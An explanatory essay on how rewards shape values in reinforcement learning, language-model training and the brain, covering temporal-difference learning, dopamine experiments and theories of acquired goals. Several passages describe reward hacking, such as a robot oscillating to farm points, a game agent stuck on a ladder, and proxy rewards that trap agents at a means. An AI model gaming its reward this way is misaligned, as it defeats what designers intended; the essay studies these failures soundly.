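# How rewards shape values in humans and machines

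## What are a reward, a reward function and a value?

Animals, people and many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from rewards. A rat presses a lever more often once food has followed the press, and a chess program comes to favour moves that have led to wins. A reward is a signal of how good an outcome was, and it drives learning. In a machine the signal is a number, and in an animal it is brain activity that plays the same role. Reinforcement is the strengthening of whatever produced the rewarded action. Computer scientists call the study of such learning reinforcement learning, and psychologists and neuroscientists use its mathematics to describe animals and people. Rewards change what a learner does and may also change what it wants. This second effect is easy to misunderstand because people use "reward" and "value" to mean several different things.

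### States, actions and returns

A robot moves along a corridor of four cells, with a charger in the rightmost cell. This example simplifies a grid that Knox uses for the same purpose in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The robot's state is its current situation, here the cell it stands in. Its actions are to move one cell left or right. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, which can be fixed, such as "always go right", or a set of probabilities. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome. Here the designer gives −1 for every move until the robot reaches the charger, where the run ends.

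The return is the sum of the rewards over the run. From the leftmost cell, "always go right" takes three moves and gets a return of −3, while a robot that takes nine moves gets −9. Many designers also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the return for the three moves is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. When γ is near 0, little beyond the next reward affects the return, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1.

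A small change in the reward function can change the task completely. Suppose the designer tries to help by giving +1 for each move towards the charger and 0 for any other move. Knox asks whether an agent that maximizes this return will ever finish. It won't, because a step back loses no points and the next step forward earns another, so the robot gets the highest return by moving back and forth without ever arriving. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

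A reward function determines a ranking of possible courses of events, including gambles. Knox gives the example of a car whose designer awards 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards seem to put the three outcomes in the right order, but they also rank a drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked, because its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4. Few passengers would agree with that ranking. Some published reward functions contain cruder errors. Knox and his co-workers could compare a crash with a parked car under nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, and seven of them gave a higher return to a car that drove well and then crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

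### Three things that all get called "value"

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the return a learner can expect from that state onwards, and the value function is the learner's estimate of this value for every state. In the corridor, without discounting and with the policy "always go right", the values of the first three cells are −3, −2 and −1. Each move brings the same reward, but the third cell has a higher value than the first because it is closer to the end. A state that brings a bad reward can still have a high value if good rewards usually follow it.

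People also use "values" in a different sense, to mean the things that a person or an AI system wants for their own sake and acts to bring about. Each of these is called an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the difference between ends and means with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case they have a high value for her only as a means. Her choice is the same either way, but a helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

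Moral values are a third thing. They concern what is good or right, or what people believe is good or right. An agent's ends need not be good, or even correspond to anything real. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) imagines a man called Kurt who optimizes for holiness. De Font-Reaulx argues that this end can explain everything Kurt does, even if nothing is holy.

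### Learning a value from prediction errors

Nobody hands a learner its value function, so it has to build one from experience. Temporal-difference learning does this by correcting each forecast in the light of what comes next:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the present state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward received between them, and V is the current estimate of value. The prediction error δ (delta) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value the learner had expected. The learner then adds a fraction α of this error to its old estimate, where α is the learning rate.

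De Font-Reaulx's example is a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. No further reward follows the cheese, so V(s′) is 0. The mouse starts with no expectations.

| Pairing | Value of the sound before | Prediction error δ | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.19 |
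| 3 | 0.19 | 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 | 0.271 |

After ten pairings the value of the sound is about 0.65, and after forty-four it is 0.99. The food is just as rewarding as before, but the error is almost zero, so the value barely changes with further pairings. If the experimenter instead plays the sound without food after the third pairing, the error is 0 − 0.271 and the value drops to about 0.244.

The rule also gives value to earlier events that predict the sound. Suppose that after the third pairing a lamp begins to light up before the sound. When the sound follows the lamp, no food has come yet, so r is 0, but the sound is now worth 0.271. The error is 0 + 0.271 − 0, and the lamp acquires a value of about 0.027. In this way a learner can come to value a long series of signs and steps that lead to food, although only the food is rewarding. Dopamine cells in the brain appear to signal an error of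 much this form. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the mouse now likes the sound for its own sake or merely expects food.

### Changing a policy directly

A learner can also do without a value function and adjust its policy straight away. Policy-gradient methods, on which most reinforcement learning for language models rests, use a rule of this kind:

θ ← θ + α(R − b)∇ log π(a|s)

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the adjustable numbers that make up the policy, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The last term, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which changing θ makes the action just taken more probable. R is the return that followed the action, and b is a baseline, often the average return so far. The update makes the action more probable if the return was above the baseline, with a larger change for a higher return, and less probable if the return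 was below it.

For example, a policy might have two actions, A and B, with one adjustable score for each. The probability of an action is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity for both actions. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The agent happens to choose A and receives a reward of 1. The learning rate is again 0.1 and the baseline is 0. The direction term for these scores is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The score of A therefore rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the score of B falls by the same amount, which raises the probability of A from 50% to about 52.5%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 55%, a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 47.5%, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged.

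The reward is used once in this calculation, to multiply the change to the policy. The policy takes in the state and puts out an action, and the rule doesn't require it to take in the reward as well. A robot that couldn't sense its reward would learn just as well, provided the training program had the number. Designers can show an agent its reward, and a clever enough agent might work out how it is scored, but learning doesn't depend on either. The AI researcher Alex Turner uses this point to argue that a trained agent need not want reward at all.

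### How developers make language models

A language model is a large neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the network to make that token more probable. This stage trains the network by imitation and uses no reward. The resulting network can continue almost any text and has learned a great deal about people and their aims. Developers then usually train it further, again by imitation, on examples of good answers.

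Reinforcement learning comes after that. The network is now the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and the response is the action (one can also treat each token as a separate action). The designer could simply write down the reward in the corridor, but it is less obvious what the reward should be for a language model. Knox puts three question marks where the reward would go in his sketch of a language model as an agent.

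One answer is to learn the reward from people. Human judges see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses in a way that fits their choices. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), of the difference between their scores, so a response with a score of 2 should beat one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Knox objects that the learned scoring function is not a reward function in the ordinary sense, and points out that some methods use the comparisons to adjust the policy without learning a reward function at all.

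The other source of reward is an automatic grader, a program that scores the output, for example by running the model's code against tests or checking the answer to a mathematics problem. In one common scheme, the model answers the same question several times and the average score serves as the baseline. If one answer in four is right and earns 1, and the rest earn 0, the baseline is 0.25. The training program then makes the right answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of 0.25. An automatic grader doesn't limit the model to what its teachers can do. Knox, a critic of careless reward design, thinks that a well-formulated problem of this sort can lead to performance far beyond anything humans could demonstrate or identify through their preferences.

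### When a means gets the reward of an end

Human judges favour a response, or a move in a game, partly because of what they expect it to lead to, so their choices reflect value as well as reward. Marklund and colleagues asked what happens when a learning system confuses the two. Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds at each step only with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, which is only a means to the terminal goal and has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which is what people actually want and has a large reward M. From the terminal goal it returns to the common state.

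Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It collects 99 points in 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step, and no policy does better. Now suppose the reward function gives the means 5 points instead of −1 because of where it leads. The same policy collects 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, but an agent that stays at the means collects 5 at every step. By the original rewards, which reflect what people wanted, this agent gets −1 at every step, and no policy does worse. Marklund and colleagues call this severe misalignment.

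*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also proves a general result for this example. The proxy reward function is a mixture of (1 − β) parts true reward and β parts value. However small β is, there are values of M and ε for which an agent that maximizes the proxy gets stuck at the means. According to the formulas in the paper's extended version, when M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this happens once β exceeds about 0.02, which means that value makes up just over 2% of the mixture.

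The standard way of learning from comparisons can produce a far worse mixture. Suppose people compare two single steps that start from the same state, and choose by the reward so far plus the value of the state each step leads to. The reward so far is the same for both steps, so only the difference in value affects the choice. A learning system built on the assumption that people choose by reward alone will treat this difference as a difference in reward, and with unlimited data it learns the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an agent trained on that function gets stuck whenever M is greater than about 1.01.

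The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real settings. They expect problems when an agent can't often return to states with high reward but can often return to states with high value and poor reward. Their example is an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high while it climbed, which fits the theory, but one stuck agent is slim evidence about how common the error is. In another game, *Private Eye*, Marklund and colleagues trace part of a similar failure to a different flaw. Rewarding progress also isn't always harmful. Andrew Ng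 and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best, though a reward model fitted to human choices isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policies in this way.

### Teacher or target

In the textbook account of reinforcement learning, reward has two roles. It is used to correct the learner, as in the worked updates above, and its long-run total is what the agent is supposed to maximize. De Font-Reaulx doubts that anything in a human being plays both roles. A signal that updates the brain must be simple and largely inborn, like the response to sugar, whereas people seem to aim at things like a proof of the Goldbach conjecture (an unsolved problem about prime numbers) or their children's happiness. He proposes that reward signals inform the mind about what is worth having, much as signals from the retina inform it about how far away an object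 is, but are not themselves what the mind is after. A related question arises for a network trained by policy gradient. Training with reward demonstrably changes the network, but the update rule leaves open whether the network represents reward at all, let alone aims at it.

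## What is the reward function of a human being?

Nobody wrote down a reward function for human beings, as the designer of the corridor robot did for the robot, so researchers have to infer ours from the brain and from what people do. Most of the evidence about the brain comes from rats, mice and monkeys, and much of it concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain nerve cells release to influence other cells. The relevant dopamine cells lie in the midbrain and send fibres to regions involved in motivation and planning, especially the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex that includes the nucleus accumbens.

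### Dopamine and the prediction error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from single dopamine cells in awake monkeys with the temporal-difference rule. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the cells fired in response to the light and no longer to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fired less than normal at the moment when the juice would have come. That moment was more than a second after the light and nothing in between marked the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when to expect the juice.

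The temporal-difference rule produces the same pattern. Suppose the juice gives a reward of 1, γ is 1, and the monkey expects nothing before the light.

| Trial | Error δ at the light | Error δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained monkey, juice arrives | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Trained monkey, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Trained monkey, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

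The cells fire a burst where the error is 1, keep their normal rate where it is 0 and fall below that rate where it is −1. Dopamine can't simply be the reward, because a trained monkey's dopamine cells no longer respond to the juice, even though the juice is as good as ever. In the equation, dopamine corresponds to δ, and the reward r is one of the quantities used to calculate δ. Schultz and colleagues list a measure of reward among the inputs that such a system would need. The recordings therefore don't explain the reward function, and researchers have to look for it upstream of the dopamine cells.

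The fit was good but incomplete from the start. Each response appeared in only 55% to 80% of the cells. New sights and sounds also activated the cells the first few times they were presented, even without a reward. The model needs a separate adjustable weight for each moment after the light, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over that time.

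### Does dopamine cause learning?

Cells could follow the prediction error without affecting learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether they affect it, using an effect called blocking. They taught rats that a sound meant sugar water, then played the sound with a light before giving them sugar water. These rats learned less about the light than rats that had trained with a different sound. The familiar sound already predicted the sugar water, so there was little prediction error to learn from.

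The experimenters then created an error artificially. They used rats whose dopamine cells contained a light-sensitive protein, so that laser light from an optical fibre made the cells fire, and switched the laser on for a second as the expected sugar water arrived. When these rats later saw the cue light alone, they spent more time at the sugar-water port than two comparison groups did. One group had received the laser between trials, and the other had received it at the same moment but lacked the protein. The difference was clear on the first test trial, but over three trials it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). In another experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar water with plain water. The comparison rats soon responded less to the sound, while rats that received stimulation with the water kept going to the port. The stimulated rats were still quicker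 to respond a day later, with the laser off.

To test whether the stimulation simply made the sugar water better, the experimenters stimulated the cells while rats drank one of two flavours they liked equally. The rats' preference didn't change. In other settings, though, stimulation makes things attractive. Schultz and colleagues describe experiments in which rats pressed a bar to excite these pathways electrically, and often chose this over food and sex. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes monkeys that saw two neutral images, one followed by juice and the other by juice plus stimulation of dopamine cells. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they preferred the second image.

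### More than one number

The error in the temporal-difference rule is a single number that measures value. A rat that learned only from this error would learn how good the next thing will be, but not what it will be. Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017), in *Optogenetic Blockade of Dopamine Transients Prevents Learning Induced by Changes in Reward Features*, found that dopamine matters for both kinds of learning. When they suppressed the brief bursts of dopamine, rats failed to learn from an added reward or from a change of flavour that made the reward neither better nor worse.

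Rats also learn that one neutral event follows another when there is no reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine during this kind of learning and found that its release followed errors in predicting the neutral cues. Other experiments cast doubt on the usual interpretation of the stimulation studies. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), rats received stimulation while they learned which events went together. They came to associate the earlier cues with whatever came next, but the cues acquired no value of their own. The rats in the blocking experiment could have learned in either way, since a rat will go to the port whether it has come to value the light or has learned that the light means sugar water.

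Dopamine cells also differ from one another. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to make different movements in response to different sounds. At the back of the striatum, dopamine followed the difference between the movement a mouse made and the movement expected of it. This signal strengthened whatever the mouse did repeatedly, whether or not it was rewarded. The signal couldn't support learning from reward by itself, but together with the reward signal it made established responses more stable. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), a research institute in Lisbon, reports that different dopamine cells jointly map the possible sizes and times of future rewards, whereas the standard theory uses a single average.

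The original temporal-difference rule has also gained support. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) reports that briefly stimulating cells in the striatum that influence the dopamine cells changed dopamine release first in one direction and then in the other. The rule predicts this double response because it adds a state's value when that state comes next and subtracts it one step later. The researchers found the pattern in all three parts of the striatum they tested.

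*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) concludes that the resemblance between dopamine and reward prediction errors is among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but that the theory built on it will probably be heavily revised or replaced. Several groups now propose that different dopamine cells serve several value functions in parallel. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) likewise argues that the signal carries information that a single value leaves out. The corridor robot received its reward as one number per step, but it is uncertain whether anything in a human brain has that form.

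### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the late 1980s that liking and wanting are separate processes, and that dopamine produces wanting. Liking is the pleasure of having a thing. Wanting, in their technical sense, is the pull that a thing or a sign of it exerts on attention and action, and it can occur without any conscious wish. In their view, the common description of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical confuses the two.

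Berridge and Robinson measured liking by facial expression. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. When the researchers used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine fibres to the striatum, the rats stopped looking for food and would have starved without a feeding tube, but they still licked their lips when sugar was put in their mouths. Extra dopamine increased wanting but not liking. Mice with a mutation that leaves more dopamine between their nerve cells ran to a sweet food more eagerly than normal mice but showed no more signs of enjoying it. Opioid drugs do increase the signs of pleasure when researchers inject them into certain small areas of the nucleus accumbens.

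In an experiment that Berridge published in 2013 with another colleague, Mike Robinson, rats learned to keep away from a lever whose appearance meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt in their new condition. A value built up from past errors would still have been negative, so the rats must have combined their memory of what the lever predicted with the present state of their bodies. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a similar finding, that the dopamine response to a particular reward drops at once when that reward loses its appeal.

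A rat's face may not be a good measure of its pleasure. The evidence that a loss of dopamine removes the drive to eat is much firmer, and it would be hard to explain if dopamine served only learning. Dopamine could serve both learning and motivation. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in rats rises gradually as they approach a reward they fully expect. This looks more like motivation than surprise, although a modified temporal-difference rule can reproduce it. In any case, pleasure is a poor guide to what a human being's reward function contains, because what teaches people, what attracts them and what pleases them can differ, and in addiction they seem to differ greatly.

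### A part that learns and a part that steers

If dopamine carries the error, something else in the brain has to supply the reward. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that the reward function is centred on the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two evolutionarily old regions at the base of the brain. He also argues that every human desire, including the desires for friendship and justice, comes directly or indirectly from this reward function.

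An *Asterisk* article about his work describes the two parts of his scheme. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum. It can do little at birth and gradually learns to model the world, make plans and predict how they will turn out. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are largely innate and change little during life. They control reflexes and produce the signals that the learning subsystem learns from. They also do their own sensory processing. The superior colliculus, for example, detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

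This raises the problem of how innate circuits can respond to learned concepts. A young scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires and feels ashamed. The bad feeling presumably involves an innate signal, but no gene could specify a circuit for recognizing an eminent scientist. Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives input from many cells in the learning subsystem and is trained to predict one particular innate response, such as goosebumps, crying or flight. Training strengthens the inputs that help with the prediction and weakens the others. If a child's innate circuits react to an angry face, an assessor learns which thoughts and situations precede that reaction. Years later, the thought of a colleague's contempt can activate the assessor without an angry face. The steering subsystem then uses the assessor's output to compute the next reward.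 One assessor predicts how good a thought is overall, and Byrnes suspects that there are hundreds or thousands of others.

Some parts of this scheme have stronger evidence than others. Researchers have found groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and the search for company after isolation, so innate circuits do more than regulate hunger and pain. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution put most of its specific instructions there, though it doesn't show what the cells do. The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is disputed. Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably disagree, since they think the cortex contains innate modules for particular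 tasks.

The Thought Assessors are a conjecture, but two findings in other animals make them more plausible. Dopamine cells in young songbirds respond to how closely a note matches their memory of a tutor's song, so a reward signal can depend on something the bird has learned. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Nobody has identified the assessors in a human brain, however, and *Asterisk* concedes that the hypotheses about them are not fully worked out as biology or as algorithms.

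Byrnes also argues that if the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, always returned 0, the program would act at random forever and never begin to fight for justice. This makes it plausible that something has to give a learner its direction, but it doesn't show that only the hypothalamus and brainstem could do so in a human being.

### Why evolution doesn't reward fitness

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, but a reward for leaving descendants would be almost useless for learning. According to *Asterisk*, an animal that had to learn from its own death or failure to mate would learn too late. Animals instead find food, warmth, play and exploration rewarding, all of which tended to help their ancestors survive and reproduce.

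In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned this idea into a definition, in a paper called *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They distinguished the reward function R, from which an agent learns, from a fitness function F, which scores its whole life. The best reward function is the one whose learner ends up with the highest fitness on average:

R* = argmax_R E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's history over a lifetime of learning from R, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into. Under this definition, R* does not have to equal F.

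They then tested many reward functions on simple simulated agents. In one world, an agent's fitness depended only on how much of the time it was not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward function also took account of thirst. In another world, an agent could open boxes, but they held no food until halfway through its life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the beginning. An agent with this reward function learned to open boxes early in life, when doing so did not improve its fitness, and was good at it by the time they held food.

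The researchers searched through reward functions by computer rather than simulating biological evolution, so their result shows only what selection could favour. The advantage also comes from the learner's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in 2010 that an agent with unlimited ability to plan would gain nothing from a reward function that differed from its designer's goal. Humans have short lives and limited foresight, so it makes sense that they enjoy sugar and games for their own sake and rarely think about how many descendants they will leave. The same reasoning explains why a reward function can serve its owner badly in a new environment. For example, sweetness was a good guide to nourishment before sweets were widely sold.

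### Innate signals

De Font-Reaulx compares three accounts of what people are after, a question that a theory of where reward signals come from leaves open. The simplest, nativism, identifies reward with the signals that food, sex, bodily harm and the like set off innately. On this view, money and the sound that predicts cheese have value only because a person or mouse expects innate rewards to follow. De Font-Reaulx finds nativism implicit in much of neuroscience, and it fits the temporal-difference rule well because the same things always produce the same kind of signal. Byrnes's theory is also nativist, with a much longer list of innate signals.

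The main objection to nativism is that it seems to turn love and science into mere means to reward. If people ultimately aim at reward, and reward consists of innate signals, then a mother who cares for her child is really trying to get more of those signals. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to psychological hedonism, the theory that everyone ultimately seeks only pleasure. Nativism also implies that the best possible life would be spent wireheading, which means manipulating the reward signal directly instead of changing what it was meant to track. Most people wouldn't want to spend their lives pressing a button that stimulated their reward circuits. They see even milder cases, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as something to resist.

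A nativist can reply by separating the cause of a desire from its object. Innate signals may have led the mother to care about her child, but the object of her care is now the child, not the signals. She may pay for life insurance that will help the child only after her own death, when she can no longer receive any signal. The temporal-difference rule allows for this, because it stores a value for a situation, and an agent can act on that value without thinking about the signals that produced it. A longer list of innate signals also helps, since curiosity and affection need not derive from food and sex. But if reward signals explain only how people came to want things, the nativist needs another account of what people want.

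### Goals

On the goal-based view, something is rewarding when it satisfies a goal, including acquired goals such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. De Font-Reaulx attributes this view to Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who asked in their 2019 article *Where Does Value Come From?* who or what supplies the reward in a living creature. They proposed that animals track their present state and a desired state along several dimensions, and act to reduce the distance between them.

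Thirst is the easiest case. Suppose the ideal amount of water in the body is 100 units, and the reward for a drink is how much closer it brings the body to that ideal. A person at 60 who drinks 20 units goes from 40 units away to 20 and gets a reward of 20. A person already at 100 who drinks the same amount ends up 20 units away and gets −20. The reward for the same drink depends on the drinker's state, much as the reward for salt did for the rats. Juechems and Summerfield extended the idea from bodily needs to goals that people set for themselves, such as a sum of money to save.

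Genes could fix the ideal amount of water but not the wish to prove the Goldbach conjecture, so people must acquire some of these goals. De Font-Reaulx sees a regress in saying that people learn them, because learning needs something to aim at, and on this view the goals were supposed to provide that. He also finds it odd to treat a calorie and a mathematical proof as the same kind of reward, because they play such different parts in the mind.

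Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers a way to stop the regress. His agent works at two levels. At the lower level it has one goal at a time, gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and learns in the ordinary way. At the higher level it chooses the goal. A function that depends on the agent's own state guides this choice, and he calls it a subjective function. The one he studies is the expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors that the agent can expect while it pursues a goal:

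U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

When one adds the errors up, all the value estimates in them cancel except the one for the starting state, V̂. If the agent's estimates stay fixed in the meantime, the formula reduces to

U = V − V̂

where V is the return that the agent would really get. The agent is drawn to goals that will go better than it currently estimates.

Suppose a girl estimates the value of climbing to the top of a climbing frame at 0.3, while the true value, given her ability, is 0.8. The expected prediction error is 0.5, so the frame attracts her. Once she has mastered it, her estimate is also 0.8, the error is 0, and she looks for something else. An impossible climb has a value of 0, and if she correctly expects nothing from it, the error is also 0. Such an agent therefore prefers moderately difficult goals and doesn't keep repeating what it has mastered. It also gains nothing by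 convincing itself that everything will go wonderfully, because then nothing could go better than expected.

Gershman connects this with several findings about people. In a gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on their recent prediction errors. In experiments by Chu and Schulz, four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and others high enough that they had to jump. Most children asked to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to play a game to get the pencil tended to jump. In another task, the children collected stickers from a box at the end of a spiral on the floor. All the children who were simply asked to get the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those who were playing followed the spiral. The children who were playing seem to have chosen a goal that adults wouldn't have set them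 and then pursued it efficiently.

These findings fit the theory, but other theories of curiosity and play could explain many of them. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and that no one has yet tested whether it can quantitatively predict which goals people choose. The function is also better at explaining why someone drops a goal than why she keeps one. For example, a parent doesn't lose interest in a child who is doing as well as expected. Gershman's fuller version handles such cases by adding some of the ordinary value back in, but this value comes from the goal the agent has already chosen.

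The theory still needs something given, because the girl chooses her goals but not her attraction to positive surprise. Gershman notes that one can always rewrite his two-level agent as an ordinary one with a single reward function, if the description of its state includes the agent's own condition. On this view, the regress ends in an innate preference, which a nativist could accept, although it is a preference for progress rather than for a particular object such as food.

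### Evidence

In de Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, the mind still learns from innate signals but has a different target, which he calls basic value. The mind never observes basic value directly and has to estimate it from reward signals and whatever else it knows. In his formal version, an unknown parameter θ fixes how much basic value each outcome has. The agent assigns a probability to every possible θ and revises these probabilities after each reward signal using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

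For instance, suppose a man thinks doughnuts are equally likely to have a basic value of 1 or 0. A doughnut tastes good with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. After he eats one tasty doughnut, the probability he gives to a value of 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and so does his estimate of their value. If he knows that a drug would have made the doughnut taste good in either case, the taste is no evidence of its value, and his estimate stays at 0.5.

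This is why, according to de Font-Reaulx, a rational agent of this kind has no reason to wirehead. A reward signal it has manufactured is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion it has seen through. The proposal also explains how people can change their desires by thinking. In his example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less, although no new reward signal has arrived. The proposal also avoids the regress of goals, because the target stays the same throughout life while the estimates change. On this view, love and science aren't mere means any more than food is, since all three matter to the person because they seem to have basic value.

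De Font-Reaulx argues that this is still reinforcement learning, and that the textbook version is a special case in which the signal and the target are the same number. He also shows that, under standard assumptions, the temporal-difference rule still finds the right values if the signals are correct on average. It fails if they are systematically wrong. For example, an agent whose basic value was healthy eating, but whose only signal was the taste of sugar, would never learn what was good for it.

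Basic value is harder to explain. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that moves a person to act in proportion to its size. He thinks this quantity can explain behaviour even if nothing in the world corresponds to it, as with Kurt and his holiness, and he leaves open whether anything makes estimates of it accurate. But his account of misleading signals requires a true θ. Without one, there is no fact about whether sugar has misled the man with the doughnut, and the man's estimates have nothing to approach. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 raise a similar difficulty. Something has to make a sweet taste count as evidence for a thing, and pain as evidence against it, before the person has learned anything about value. If evolution built in that connection, much of what nativists call the reward function remains under another name.

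## How do people come to want things that were not rewarding at first?

A mouse that hears a sound before every piece of cheese comes to value the sound, but perhaps only because cheese follows it. People might likewise want much of what they pursue, such as money, good marks or a reputation for honesty, only for what it brings, or they might go on wanting it even if it brought nothing. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) reviews what psychologists know about how a neutral thing becomes an acquired reward. He counts something as an acquired reward only if the learner treats it as an end in itself. Most of the experiments that meet this standard used rats.

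### Making the original reward worthless

A rat that wants a light only because food follows it should lose interest in the light once it no longer wants the food. If the rat still works for the light, it has come to want the light for its own sake.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, gave rats sugar water after a visual cue until the rats had learned the connection. They then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, a chemical that makes rats sick and puts them off whatever they have just eaten. Finally, they offered the rats a lever that turned on the cue but delivered no food, and the rats still pressed it. The rats had never pressed the lever for sugar water, so an old habit can't explain the result. When a learned cue strengthens an action that produces the cue, psychologists call the effect conditioned reinforcement.

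The test works only if the animals know that the food has lost its value. In an experiment Balleine published in 1992, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. He then fed some of them until they were full and let all the rats press the lever without getting any food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They had never eaten this food on a full stomach, so they hadn't learned that it was worth little in that state. When the lever delivered food again, they gave up after a few trials. A rat that keeps working for a cue might therefore just not have learned that the food has lost its value.

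In *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) tested whether rats would still work for a food cue after they stopped wanting the food. They taught eleven rats that a cue meant flavoured sugar pellets. One group then received lithium injections straight after eating the pellets, until they refused to eat them. The other group got the pellets and the injections on different days and kept its appetite for the pellets. The experimenters then took away the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. One produced the food cue for a second, and the other a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue than for the control cue (p = 0.043), and it made no detectable difference whether they still liked the pellets. An experiment with eleven rats could easily miss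 a moderate difference, but a further group, used as controls in a study of brain damage, gave the same result.

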